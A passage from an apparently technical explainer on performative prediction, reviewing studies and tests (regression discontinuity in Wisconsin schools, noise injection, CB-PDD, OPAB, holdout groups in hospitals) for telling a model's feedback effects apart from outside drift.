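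To find out whether errors would grow, Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised all the price estimates by an average of 20%. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weekly rounds. The researchers call such disturbances short-lived, though 60 weeks is a long time for someone selling a house. Prices recovered mainly because each effect in the chain is below one, which is also why retraining settles when feedback is weak. If asking prices were the only link, an error of 20% would shrink to 14.7%, then 10.7%, then 7.9%. Averaging over many homes also cancels individual errors.

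A loop of this strength would also delay the response to real changes. If sellers give the estimate a weight of 73% and their own judgement 27%, and homes become permanently 10% more valuable, asking prices would rise by only 2.7% in the first round and 4.7% by the second. The sudden change would look like slow exogenous drift in the prices.

### The pandemic as an outside shock

Fu and colleagues then looked for the same fading in real data. They needed a disturbance from outside Zillow, so they used the declaration of a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020.

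The researchers took homes that were listed in the four weeks before the declaration and found a buyer after it. The owners had set their asking prices without knowing what was coming, so the ratio of sale price to asking price reflected the buyers' sudden change of mood. For each zip code, the researchers removed the part of this ratio that the characteristics of the homes and the area would predict, then subtracted the same measure for 2019. They used the remainder as their estimate of the local disturbance and compared zip codes where it was above one percentage point with those where it was below minus one.

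| Homes listed in 2020 | Gap in Zillow's estimate before listing | Gap in asking price | Gap in sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 5.6% | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| July–August | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| November–December | 4.0% | 2.3% | −2.7% |

The estimated gaps have standard errors of about 2 to 3 percentage points. In the ten months before the shock, the two groups of zip codes hardly differed. A gap then opened, but from September onwards none of the gaps was statistically significant. Fu and colleagues conclude that the market corrected itself within a few months.

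The table supports the researchers on prices, but less well on the estimates. There, the gap in the last two months was almost as large as in July and August, and it stopped being statistically significant partly because the data were noisy. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may include real and lasting changes in what buyers wanted, but argue that these would have kept the gap open and so made their finding harder to reach. That argument does not cover real but temporary changes, such as a few months' dislike of crowded neighbourhoods, which would have faded on their own.

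The pandemic comparison also addresses a narrower question than the algorithm updates did. Every zip code had Zillow's estimates, so researchers cannot use the pandemic to measure how much of the gap the estimates caused. They can only test whether the gap kept growing, as it would have if the feedback loop had been strong enough. The explanation for the result is also open to interpretation. In the first version of the study, from 2022, Fu and colleagues credited Zillow's safeguards and users who trusted the estimates less when they conflicted with the market. In the 2023 version, they put more weight on the size of the effects. Zillow does remove estimates more often when they are far from the asking price, so both explanations may be true.

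### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A cut-off allows a comparison between people who face the same economy at the same time. If a lender adds a surcharge when an applicant's forecast default risk is above 8%, applicants at 7.9% and 8.1% are nearly the same risk, but only the second group pays it. A recession affects both groups. Any sudden difference in defaults at the cut-off should therefore come from the surcharge, provided that nothing else changes there and that applicants cannot manipulate their forecasts to avoid it. An unusually large number of applicants just below 8% would suggest that some had manipulated theirs.

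Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, applied this method, known as regression discontinuity, to Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The state's education department launched it in 2012 to forecast whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. The system gives each pupil a score, the estimated probability of graduating, and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

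A before-and-after comparison would have been poor because much else in the schools changed over the decade. The researchers also could not simply compare districts that used the system with districts that ignored it, because the roughly two thirds of districts that logged in regularly tended to be larger and to have lower graduation rates than the rest.

The labels depend on a threshold of 0.785 and a margin of error of about 0.03 around each score. A pupil is labelled high risk if the score plus the margin is below the threshold, low risk if the score minus the margin is above it, and moderate otherwise. A pupil with a score of 0.754 is therefore high risk and one with 0.756 is moderate. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first.

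To estimate the jump, the researchers fitted a straight line on each side of the threshold:

Y = α + τ·H + β(u − 0.785) + γ(u − 0.785)·H.

Here Y is 1 if the pupil graduated on time and 0 otherwise, u is the score plus the margin, and H is 1 for pupils labelled high risk. τ is the vertical gap between the lines at the threshold. The analysis included only pupils within 0.01 of the threshold, in districts that logged in at least once a year.

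| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

A high-risk label may have helped students graduate, which would make the forecast self-defeating in a desirable way. An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. The system had scored about 215,000 eighth-graders with known outcomes, and fewer than 1% were close enough to the threshold for the first comparison.

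The estimate applies to pupils with scores of roughly 0.745 to 0.765. A pupil with a score of 0.3 may need far more help than a label can trigger, or may benefit more from the label, and we can't tell which from pupils near the threshold. The comparison can also overstate the total benefit. If a school has a fixed number of tutoring places, the label may move a place from one pupil to another, which creates a gap in graduation rates at the threshold without increasing the number of graduates.

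A comparison at the threshold can also miss a real effect. A counsellor who looked at scores rather than labels would treat pupils just above and just below the threshold alike, so the comparison would find no effect even if the forecasts mattered. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also tested whether the score helped to predict graduation once a model already had all the other features, an approach based on the work of Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang. Again they could not rule out that the predictions had no effect.

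Nobody knows exactly what the label led schools to do. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. A small average effect is therefore hard to interpret, since it could mean weak help for many pupils or good help for a few.

The scores had drifted, or at least did not match outcomes. Pupils graduated more often than the system forecast, and its AUC was 0.80, below the 0.86 expected at the start. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated at a rate of 80%, a gap of 45 points. Successful warnings would raise graduation above the forecasts, but they cannot plausibly explain a gap this large, because the confidence interval for their effect near the threshold ends below 12 points. Unless the warnings worked several times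 better for pupils far from the threshold, most of the mismatch came from the model itself or from outside changes.

### Causal domain shift

Wisconsin refits its models every year. The eighth-grade model for 2020–2021 was trained on data from pupils who were in that grade between 2011–2012 and 2015–2016, and the system had already scored the last three of those five groups. If warnings had kept some of those pupils in school, the new model would understate the risk for similar pupils. A refitted sepsis model would understate the risk for patients in the same way.

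Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, give an extreme example. Without a model, half of all cases end badly. A model trained on those cases identifies the risky ones, staff protect them, and only about one case in 33 ends badly. The operator then retrains on the new records. The new model finds hardly any risk, staff protect nobody, and half of the cases end badly again.

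They treat the periods before and after a launch as two domains, meaning two settings that produce data in different ways. A switch D is 0 when the predictions cannot affect outcomes and 1 when they can, and θ again stands for the model's parameters. Three quantities follow:

- The deployment effect is E[Y | do(D = 1, θ)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)], the change in the average outcome from switching the model on.
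- The retraining effect is the difference in the average outcome between deploying the new version and keeping the old one.
- Performative bias is E[Y | X, do(D = 1, θ)] − E[Y | X, do(D = 0)], the amount by which the model has shifted the outcomes of people with given features.

To estimate any of these, the operator needs to know about a domain where it has no outcome data. Boeken and colleagues show that data from the other domain are not enough unless the operator can randomize the deployment or make further assumptions. They assume that the operator has a domain pivot, a set of variables recorded in both periods that accounts for the whole difference the switch makes. Once the analyst knows a case's values for these variables, it no longer matters whether the case comes from before or after the launch.

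For a lender, the pivot might be the borrower's features together with the interest rate. Suppose loan officers waive the surcharge more or less haphazardly for 200 of the 1,000 riskier borrowers after the launch. If 15% of the 800 who pay the surcharge default, and 10% of the other 200 do, the group's default rate is 14%.

1. The lender uses the loans made after the launch to learn how default depends on features and rate.
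2. It applies this relation to the riskier borrowers from before the launch, all of whom paid the standard rate. The predicted default rate is 10%.
3. It fits a second model to these predictions using the features alone. This model forecasts what would happen without the surcharge, and the lender can use it to set rates without learning from its own effects.

The performative bias is 4 percentage points. A lender that has charged similar borrowers different rates can also use the method before a launch to estimate what a new pricing model would do.

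This method depends on strict conditions. If officers waived the surcharge for people they trusted, the 200 were safer than they appear on file and the estimate of 10% is too low. If nobody got a waiver, step 1 has no data on riskier borrowers at the standard rate, and the lender again faces the problem of deterministic predictions. The model must also not affect the features, so there can be no gaming, and the launch date must be unrelated to outside changes that affect the outcome.

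A lender that kept its old outcomes can test the last condition. If the riskier borrowers defaulted at 7% before the launch, but the method estimates 10%, something other than the surcharge has raised their risk by 3 percentage points. This check goes beyond the formal method, and it works only if the pivot is sound. Boeken and colleagues demonstrated the method on their simulated example, so we don't yet know how well it works on messy operational records.

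### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Effect it measures | Main assumption | If a recession starts in the month of the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after a launch | Everything the model changes | Nothing else changed | The lender blames the model for all of it |
| Release of a new version | The switch from old to new predictions | Nobody revalued the same features at the same moment | Little harm, unless it hits the cases whose forecasts changed |
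| Staggered rollout | The launch, in the places served early | The places would have moved alike | It cancels out if it hits all places equally |
| Cut-off | The decision, for cases near the line | Cases on either side are alike | It cancels out |
| Outside shock | Whether the loop keeps a disturbance alive | Places hit differently would otherwise have moved alike | The lender can use the recession as the shock |
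| Domain pivot | The launch, or the risk without the model | The pivot accounts for the whole difference | It distorts the estimate |

The designs that best remove the effects of outside change also measure the least of the model's influence. Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off removes the effect of a recession, because it affects both groups, but it also removes every reaction to the model that both groups share. If all applicants open extra credit lines to raise their scores, or good customers leave because they dislike automated pricing, both groups change together and the jump at the cut-off stays the same. A lender could therefore find no effect at its cut-off even if its model were causing most of the drift.

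Using two designs gives the lender a partial check. In the rollout example, the model added 8 defaults per thousand borrowers. Suppose a cut-off comparison finds that the surcharge adds 10 defaults per thousand among borrowers near the line, and that half of all borrowers pay it. If the effect were the same for everyone who pays, the surcharge would account for 5 of the 8 extra defaults. The other 3 might come from a stronger effect on the riskiest borrowers, from safe customers who left, or from regions that were never quite comparable. The lender could check whether safe customers left by looking at who stopped applying in region A after January.

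## Tests that randomize the predictions

Natural comparisons use whatever control group is available, so each requires an assumption about how similar the groups are. An operator can drop that assumption by randomly altering some of its predictions. A recession, for example, then affects the cases with altered predictions as much as the rest, apart from chance, so any systematic difference between the two groups comes from the predictions. Researchers have proposed tests that look for this difference in people's later features, in the mix of people who turn up, or in their outcomes.

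### Adding noise to published predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that classifies results as news, partly by how often people click on them. If the search engine features the ones it classifies as news, people click on them more, and the classifier rates them higher still. Switching the featuring off for some queries would reveal this loop. But in large companies many models use each other's output, and nobody can list in advance every way a prediction might affect later ones. Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random amount to each prediction before anything uses it, and check whether the model's next prediction for the same case depends on that amount.

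A card issuer could do this with customers it scores every month. Suppose it cuts the credit limit of customers with a high forecast risk. They then use a larger share of their limit, which raises the model's forecast the next month, even without retraining. The issuer expresses its forecasts in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default) and adds or subtracts 0.1 by coin toss, so a forecast of 8% becomes 8.8% or 7.3%.

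If ŷₜ is this month's forecast, ν the noise and β the strength of the feedback, next month's forecast is

ŷₜ₊₁ = [forecast without feedback + β·ŷₜ] + β·ν.

The bracket contains everything else that moves forecasts, such as a recession, a seasonal dip or the tendency of extreme forecasts to drift back towards the average. None of it is related to ν, because the issuer drew ν at random. The issuer can therefore estimate β by regressing the new forecasts on the old noise:

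β̂ = Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, ν) / Var(ν).

If a recession raises every customer's outcome by 0.30 and β is 0.2, outcomes rise by 0.32 for customers whose predictions had 0.1 added and by 0.28 for those whose predictions had 0.1 subtracted, leaving aside whatever β·ŷₜ adds to both groups. Dividing the 0.04 gap in outcomes by the 0.2 gap in noise gives 0.2, which is β. The recession cancels out because it raised both groups' outcomes equally.

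The standard error of the estimate is the standard deviation of next month's forecasts divided by (standard deviation of the noise × √n), where n is the number of customers. If forecasts vary between customers with a standard deviation of 1.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on 100,000 customers gives a standard error of 0.047. That is small enough to detect feedback of 0.2 but not 0.05. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling the number of customers.

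Most of the variation in next month's forecasts is predictable, though, because a customer's forecast usually resembles last month's. Wager and colleagues show that the issuer can first predict the new forecast from the old one and then relate only the remainder to the noise. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.016. The simple regression would need nine times as many customers to reach that precision.

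The same two steps work when feedback isn't linear, for example when the issuer cuts limits only above a forecast of 10%. The first step fits a curve for the trend, and the second fits another for the feedback, which may include a jump. But if the model raises every customer's next forecast by the same amount, that shift becomes part of the trend curve, and the issuer will mistake it for exogenous drift. The researchers "rather arbitrarily" set the average feedback to zero and estimate only how feedback differs between high and low forecasts.

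### A pilot on historical logs

Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that a search engine was about to connect more closely to other models. They wanted early warning of harmful feedback loops, but their pilot used only simulated feedback. They took about 100,000 cases from historical logs, fitted the classifier on half, and added simulated feedback to the other half with about six rules. A typical rule raised a feature by a random amount in the next period if the feature was already high and the published prediction was above zero in log-odds. They simulated five periods, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

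The estimated curve matched the general shape of the feedback they had written in. The case was fairly hard because the rules broke the assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. It was easier in another respect, because they had good reason to expect a jump at zero and set the method to check for one there. The average feedback was small compared with the classifier's ordinary noise.

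Three of the four researchers, Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, returned to the method in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015), which describes a classifier that estimates whether a search query has commercial intent, using the expected cost of an ad click as a feature. If the advertising team fetches more ads for queries that score high, advertisers bid against each other, clicks cost more, and the score rises again. The researchers recommend giving other teams only the noisy predictions, without telling them about the noise. A team that could read the original score would react to that instead, and the test would not detect its reaction.

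They also used the estimate to correct the predictions. They simulated a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 items, with a feedback strength of 0.3, and each week subtracted the estimated feedback from the model's input. Without any correction, the feedback caused a lasting error. With noise of 0.1, the first predictions were about as bad as uncorrected ones, and the error then fell quickly but unevenly. Noise of 0.7 was about right. Noise of 1.3 made the early predictions worse, with little benefit later. The simulated feedback was exactly linear, as the correction assumes, so these results are a best case for the method.

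Correcting for feedback is worthwhile only if the feedback is large enough to justify the added noise. Wager and colleagues give the squared error from ignoring linear feedback as β² times the average squared prediction. If predictions are typically about 1 in size, ignoring feedback of β = 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error, the same amount as adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

### A checkerboard of assigned labels

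The noise test requires the model to score the same case repeatedly, but most loan applicants appear once. Gower-Winter and colleagues look instead at which cases arrive. Their test, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD), temporarily replaces the model's predictions with labels that don't depend on the model. By default, it uses one feature with values from −1 to 1 and labels cases 1 if the value is positive and 0 if it is negative. It swaps the labels after each trial, which is a set number of cases, until the test ends.

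In lending, people who get a loan may encourage similar people to apply, so the approved side of the board should gain applicants and then lose them after the labels are swapped. Outside changes don't depend on the swaps. If a new university opens and more young people apply, the side they fall on grows whichever label it has, and over many trials this growth counts equally for both labels.

For each trial, the test calculates how much the density of correctly labelled cases changed between the first 100 cases and the last 100, and does the same for wrongly labelled cases. After the last trial, a Mann–Whitney test checks whether one set of changes tends to rank above the other. In a self-fulfilling loop, a correct label should attract more cases of the same kind.

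The researchers tested this on simulated data with 100,000 cases per run, trials of 1,000 cases and 50 runs per setting. They set the test to raise false alarms 1% of the time, but it raised them in 0% to 20% of runs without feedback, depending on the setting. They call this promising, but a test with a true rate of 1% would almost never raise ten alarms in 50 runs, which is the 20% result. The two sets of changes may not be independent, since a larger share of correct labels in a window means a smaller share of wrong ones. If they mirrored each other exactly, the nominal 1% would become about 7%.

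In simulations of self-defeating loops, the test raised an alarm in 10% of runs with no feedback and 4% with the weakest feedback. It detected a loop ten times as strong in half of the runs and a loop a hundred times as strong in all of them. The strength is a setting in the simulator, and the researchers say it isn't clear what it corresponds to in practice.

### How the checkerboard copes with outside drift

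To imitate sudden exogenous drift, Gower-Winter and colleagues moved all the groups of cases to new random positions several times per run. These jumps alone rarely caused an alarm. When there was also real feedback, the test detected it somewhat less often as the jumps became more frequent, and much less often once they were more frequent than the swaps.

Gradual drift had little effect on the test in most runs, but the researchers describe an exception. If a cluster of cases moves from one side of the board to the other within a trial, the test can falsely detect feedback or miss real feedback. An outside rhythm that matches the label swaps would cause the same errors. For example, a lender that swapped labels every month could be misled by customers who apply every other month. Choosing the labels at random at the start of each trial would largely remove this risk, but CB-PDD swaps them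 on a fixed schedule.

The test also loses power when the deployed model keeps handling some of the cases. In one experiment, the test ran alongside a simple model that predicted 1 whenever the feature was above zero, and that model's predictions created their own self-fulfilling loop.

| Share of cases the model handles | Loops detected, two regions | Loops detected, four regions |
|---|---|---|
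| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 99% | 2% | 0% |

The model soon reached a stable state, with nearly all the cases above zero in class 1 and the rest in class 0. After that, the data stopped changing, so the test had nothing to detect, even though the model had shaped all the data. The test may therefore find nothing at a lender that has used the same model for years, even if that model is the reason its applicants look as they do. The researchers suggest starting with the checkerboard alone and gradually handing cases over to the model.

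They also compared CB-PDD with the drift alarms ADWIN and DDM. When paired with the model above on data without outside drift, ADWIN detected all but the weakest loops and did better than CB-PDD, though its alarms didn't identify the cause of the drift. DDM detected no loops, because they made the model more accurate. When the model's predictions were random and so caused no drift, neither alarm was reliable.

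The last experiment used real records with artificial feedback. The test detected nearly all feedback loops except the weakest in data on drinking water and loan approvals. In card payment data, where 0.172% of payments were fraudulent, it never detected feedback in either class. A window of 100 payments contains no fraud 84% of the time, so the share of fraud can't visibly grow. Windows would need about 5,800 payments to average ten frauds each, and trials would need to be at least twice that long.

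### Random predictions before deployment

Both of these tests may miss a borrower who defaults because of a surcharge. Gower-Winter and Krempl's method, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), tests the outcome directly and works before the operator has a model. For each case, the operator sets the prediction to 0 or 1 by coin toss, acts on it, and later records the outcome. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain. If the lender charges more whenever the toss gives "will default", a significantly higher default rate in that group can be attributed to the prediction, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

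If α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after a prediction of 0 and of 1, they estimate the minimum number of cases per group as

N = χ² · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where χ² is 3.841 for the usual 5% significance level. With default rates of 5% and 6%, the numerator is 0.22 − 0.0121 = 0.2079 and the denominator is 0.0002. The ratio is 1,039.5, and multiplying by 3.841 gives about 4,000 cases per group.

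A lender that used only 4,000 borrowers per group would have about a 50% chance of detecting the effect. The formula makes the chi-squared value equal to the critical value when the observed difference equals the true difference, which is 1 percentage point here. Random variation puts the observed difference below that in about half of samples. For an 80% chance, the lender needs to multiply N by (1.96 + 0.84)² / 1.96², or about 2.04, which gives roughly 8,200 per group.

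| Default rates in the two groups | Cases per group from the formula (50% chance) | Cases per group for an 80% chance | Defaults caused by the larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5.5% | 15,300 | 31,200 | 156 |
| 5% and 6% | 4,000 | 8,200 | 82 |
| 5% and 7% | 1,100 | 2,200 | 44 |
| 10% and 14% | 500 | 1,000 | 41 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. For example, with 1,000 borrowers per group and a base rate of 5%, a test has less than a 50% chance of detecting a rise to any rate below about 7.1%.

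They also tested a rule under which only wrong predictions change outcomes, and they consider this form of influence easier to detect than their others. Random predictions are often wrong, so they expose this influence quickly, while an accurate deployed model rarely makes the mistakes that would reveal it. This helped OPAB in a comparison with a method by Adam and others that monitors a deployed model's true positive rate (the share of actual positives it catches). OPAB gave better and more consistent results with a tenth of the data, though the researchers had to rebuild the other method from a written description.

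OPAB compares only the overall outcome rates. If a high forecast raised defaults from 5% to 7% in one half of the borrowers and lowered them from 7% to 5% in the other, both groups in the test would have a 6% default rate and OPAB would detect no effect. The researchers acknowledge that OPAB can show that predictions influence outcomes but can't rule it out. They also assume that outcomes are recorded promptly and correctly, but a lender has to wait months for defaults.

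### Clicks in an online fashion shop

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no data set collected to study this kind of influence, so they repurposed records that *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) had published from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website. The website recommends items in left, centre and right positions, and for part of the data it chose the recommendations at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl left out the centre, treated left or right as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and tested the men's and women's recommendations separately.

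Position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). Page position is only a stand-in for the forecasts a lender would test. The chi-squared test treats every case as independent, but visitors see all three positions at once, so a click on one item may take a click from another.

The effect among men was very small by the usual measure, a phi coefficient of 0.004, which the researchers call negligible. But phi shrinks when the outcome is rare, and they report that only about 0.05% of recommendations led to a click. At that rate, a phi of 0.004 means click rates of about 0.04% in one group and 0.06% in the other, a large relative difference. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) reports a click rate of about 0.35% for one position in the website's larger campaign, which would make the two rates about 0.33% and 0.37%. The relative size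 of the effect therefore depends on the click rate, which needs checking.

The researchers also drew 1,000 random samples of each size from the data. With N = 100,000, they detected the men's effect in 52% of samples. This fits the 50% chance calculated above, since the formula gives roughly that many cases per group for so small an effect. In the women's data, they detected an effect in at most 4.2% of samples at any size, in line with the 5% setting.

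Balancing the data by discarding most of the recommendations that got no click raised the share of samples in which the test detected the men's effect from 5% to 23% at N = 1,000. This leaves less data to analyze, but the shop must still collect all of it. At a click rate of 0.35%, it needs about 143,000 recommendations to get 500 clicks.

An OPAB result applies only to the period of the test, although Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that OPAB is not susceptible to drift because it runs before deployment. Drift during the test does affect both groups, but *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* found in the same website's records that the items' relative appeal changed within a single week.

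### What each test can detect

| Test | What the operator changes | Where the effect appears | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Each prediction, by a small random amount | The next prediction for the same case, through its features | Cases scored only once, or an equal shift for everybody |
| CB-PDD | Labels for whole regions, swapped on a schedule | The mix of cases that arrive | Rare classes, or a loop that has already settled |
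| OPAB | The whole prediction, by coin toss | The outcome | Effects that cancel between groups or spread to other people |

OPAB covers outcome performativity, which Kehrenberg and colleagues define as a prediction changing only the outcome of the case it is about. Extra help for pupils whom a model expects to fail fits this definition, but they note that car navigation does not straightforwardly fit. Because drivers affect each other's journeys, a test that changes the predictions for a whole area at once is more likely to detect the effect than one that changes them driver by driver.

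The three tests, like cut-off comparisons, do not detect reactions that everyone shares, such as gaming or customers leaving. The Nairobi phone experiment measured gaming by randomizing whether people could see the rule.

### From influence to a share of the loss

A significant result shows that predictions influence the data, but a lender also wants to know how much of its lost accuracy this influence explains. In the earlier retraining example, forecasts rose from 10 to 18.75 defaults per hundred loans. That rise was consistent with any feedback strength, and each strength implied a different amount of economic change. A randomized test can measure the feedback strength. Suppose the lender sets interest rates for one random group as if its forecast were 10% and for another as if it were 20%, and 15% of the first group and 20% of the second default. Defaults differ by 5 points for a 10-point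 difference in forecast, so the feedback strength is 0.5. In the retraining example, that strength implies that feedback caused the whole rise and the economy did not change.

With 1,000 borrowers per group, the difference would be significant (p is about 0.003), but the 95% confidence interval for the feedback strength would run from about 0.17 to 0.83. Over the four rounds, that range is consistent with anything from a rise of about 3 points in the outside default rate, at the lower end, to a fall of about 3 points. The lender would know that its forecasts raise defaults but not whether the economy had improved or worsened. With 10,000 borrowers per group, the uncertainty in the outside change would shrink to about 1 point either way.

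The test's average effect can also mislead, because a coin toss assigns high forecasts to some people who would never get one from the model. In the first lending example, a surcharge raised defaults by 4 points in the riskier half. Suppose it would raise them by 1 point in the safer half, which the model never surcharges. A test on everybody would find an average effect of 2.5 points. The lender would then attribute 12.5 extra defaults per thousand loans to its surcharge, instead of the true 20, and attribute the other 7.5 to the economy. The lender can avoid this by scoring the test borrowers once it has a model and estimating the effect separately for those the model would surcharge.

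An alarm from CB-PDD indicates only that the mix of cases responds to the labels, and a model can stay just as accurate when that mix changes.

### The cost of wrong predictions

Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that their test requires the operator to misclassify some cases deliberately, so another method is needed where this is impossible or unethical. Noise injection is gentler because it spreads small errors over many cases, but even a little noise can reverse a decision about someone close to a cut-off.

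OPAB is the harshest of these tests because its coin toss ignores everything the operator knows about a person. The last column of the sample-size table shows the harm if the outcome is default. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so tests for small effects cause more defaults in total than tests for large ones. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that where effects are subtle and tests are costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless some other method can detect its influence. A large lender may still have reason to test, because an undetected rise in the default rate from 5% to 5.5% among a million borrowers means 5,000 extra defaults, while the test would cause 156.

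The dating site OkCupid deliberately showed some users wrong predictions. Rudder (2014) reports in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that higher match percentages went with longer conversations, but the company worried that the percentage worked only because people believed it. To test this, the site told some pairs with a 30% match that they were a 90% match. These pairs sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. The company then told some good matches they were bad ones. Pairs did best when they were a good match and the site told them so.

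OkCupid varied the displayed percentage separately from the true one, so it could distinguish the effect of a prediction from its accuracy, which it could not do from its ordinary records. Rudder says that the company gave users the correct percentage afterwards. But according to the Prindle Institute's *Social Media Experiments*, OkCupid neither asked for nor received informed consent, although its terms mentioned that it might use people's data. One reader who had run psychology experiments commented that an independent board needed to review such plans.

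A lender can limit the harm by randomizing only in the borrower's favour, for example by giving a random half of its surcharged customers the standard rate. The lender loses income, but no borrower pays more than they would have under the model. The test also covers the people whom the surcharge affects. Hospitals often have no harmless direction in which to randomize. Gower-Winter and Krempl use palliative care as one of their motivating examples for OPAB, and randomizing there would leave to chance whether a patient gets treatment that might cure them.

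## Holdout groups that the model does not influence

Randomized tests alter the predictions that people act on. An operator can instead withhold predictions from a random group of cases and treat those cases as it would have without the model. The outcomes in this holdout group show what happens without the model's influence. Keeping a holdout for as long as the model runs also lets the operator track exogenous drift from month to month. Much of the research on holdout groups comes from hospitals.

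### Dividing a loss of accuracy

Suppose a hospital uses a model to forecast which patients will be readmitted within 30 days, and at launch the model is wrong about 10% of patients. The hospital shows doctors the forecasts for most patients, but for a random holdout group it stores the forecasts and shows them to nobody. A year later, the model is wrong about 16% of the patients whose forecasts doctors saw and 12% of the holdout group.

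exogenous part = holdout error now − error at launch = 12 − 10 = 2 points

self-induced part = exposed error now − holdout error now = 16 − 12 = 4 points

The model would therefore have lost 2 points of accuracy even if nobody had acted on its forecasts. Deployment caused the other 4 points of loss, including any interaction between deployment and outside changes. The launch figure must come from patients whom the model had not influenced, such as those discharged in the months before launch.

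The same subtraction can detect a self-fulfilling loop. If the exposed error were 9% and the holdout error 12%, the hospital's chart would show a 1-point improvement since launch, although outside changes would have raised the error by 2 points and deployment would have lowered it by 3.

Holdouts are usually small, so their error estimates are noisy. With 1,000 patients in the holdout, the 95% confidence interval around its 12% error rate is about 2 points either way, so the exogenous part of the drift could be anything from 0 to 4 points. With 10,000 patients, the margin is about 0.6 points.

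The calculation also assumes that the hospital assigns patients at random. If doctors could ask to see the forecasts of patients who worried them, the holdout would be left with the easier cases.

Outcomes must also be measured the same way in the holdout and exposed groups. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient if it had earlier predicted a high risk of readmission. The forecast then affects which patients count as readmitted. In lending, the lender uses the model to approve exposed applicants and the old scorecard to approve holdout applicants, so the two groups can differ in whose outcomes it records. Randomly accepting some applicants in both groups would give the lender comparable outcomes.

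Finally, the treatment of exposed patients must not affect the holdout. This assumption, known as no spillover, often fails.

### Updating a risk score on treated patients

Without a holdout, the hospital has to update its model on patients whose treatment the model has already influenced. Suppose one type of patient has a 40% risk of a serious complication if untreated. The hospital treats everyone with a forecast above 30%, and the treatment halves the risk.

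| Year | Forecast in use | Treated? | Risk in the hospital's records | Risk in a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40% | 40% |

After the first year, the retrained model forecasts 20%, so the hospital stops treating these patients and their risk returns to 40%. The forecast is wrong by 20 points every year, although neither the disease nor the patients have changed. If the hospital trains the model on the holdout group instead, the forecast stays at 40% and the hospital keeps treating these patients. If the holdout group's risk rose to 44%, the hospital would know that the disease itself had become more dangerous.

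Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed this cycle, which they call naive updating. The second score is right only while doctors still act on the first, but the hospital replaces the first score with the second. Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score leads to more treatment and that treatment lowers risk, so the loop is self-defeating and has exactly one stable point. As with the lender's self-defeating forecasts, the scores settle if doctors respond mildly enough, but can end up alternating between two values if doctors respond strongly.

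A risk score that settles at a stable value can still leave patients undertreated. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, where doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score might settle at 30%, because a score of 30% prompts partial treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The forecast is accurate, but the person gets less treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

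Liley and colleagues also prove by example that a hospital can improve its method of fitting models and still see performance get worse from one update to the next, which might lead managers to reject a better risk score. They write that data from earlier periods would help, but that the hospital would generally have to observe its patients more often to tell drift in the world from the effects of its own interventions.

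They accept naive updating where nobody acts on the score, for example when surgeons use it to tell patients their prognosis but not to decide whether to operate. For other cases, they suggest keeping the old score and using the new one to guide further treatment. In the 40% example, the hospital would keep treating these patients because of the first score and read the second score's 20% as their remaining risk. This avoids withdrawing treatment, but each update adds another score to keep. In a simplified case, they show that treatment can push everyone towards the same risk level, whatever it costs, and that the scores behave chaotically under some treatment rules. This part of their paper was not peer reviewed.

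### Simulations on intensive care records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a self-fulfilling loop using 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital, where about 10% of patients died. In the scenario, doctors give palliative care to patients the model predicts will die, so some who would have lived die instead. The simulation relabels false alarms as deaths, with a probability that represents the doctors' trust in the model.

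Without feedback, a model trained on the first two years and never updated did much worse than one updated every year, but with feedback it did better.

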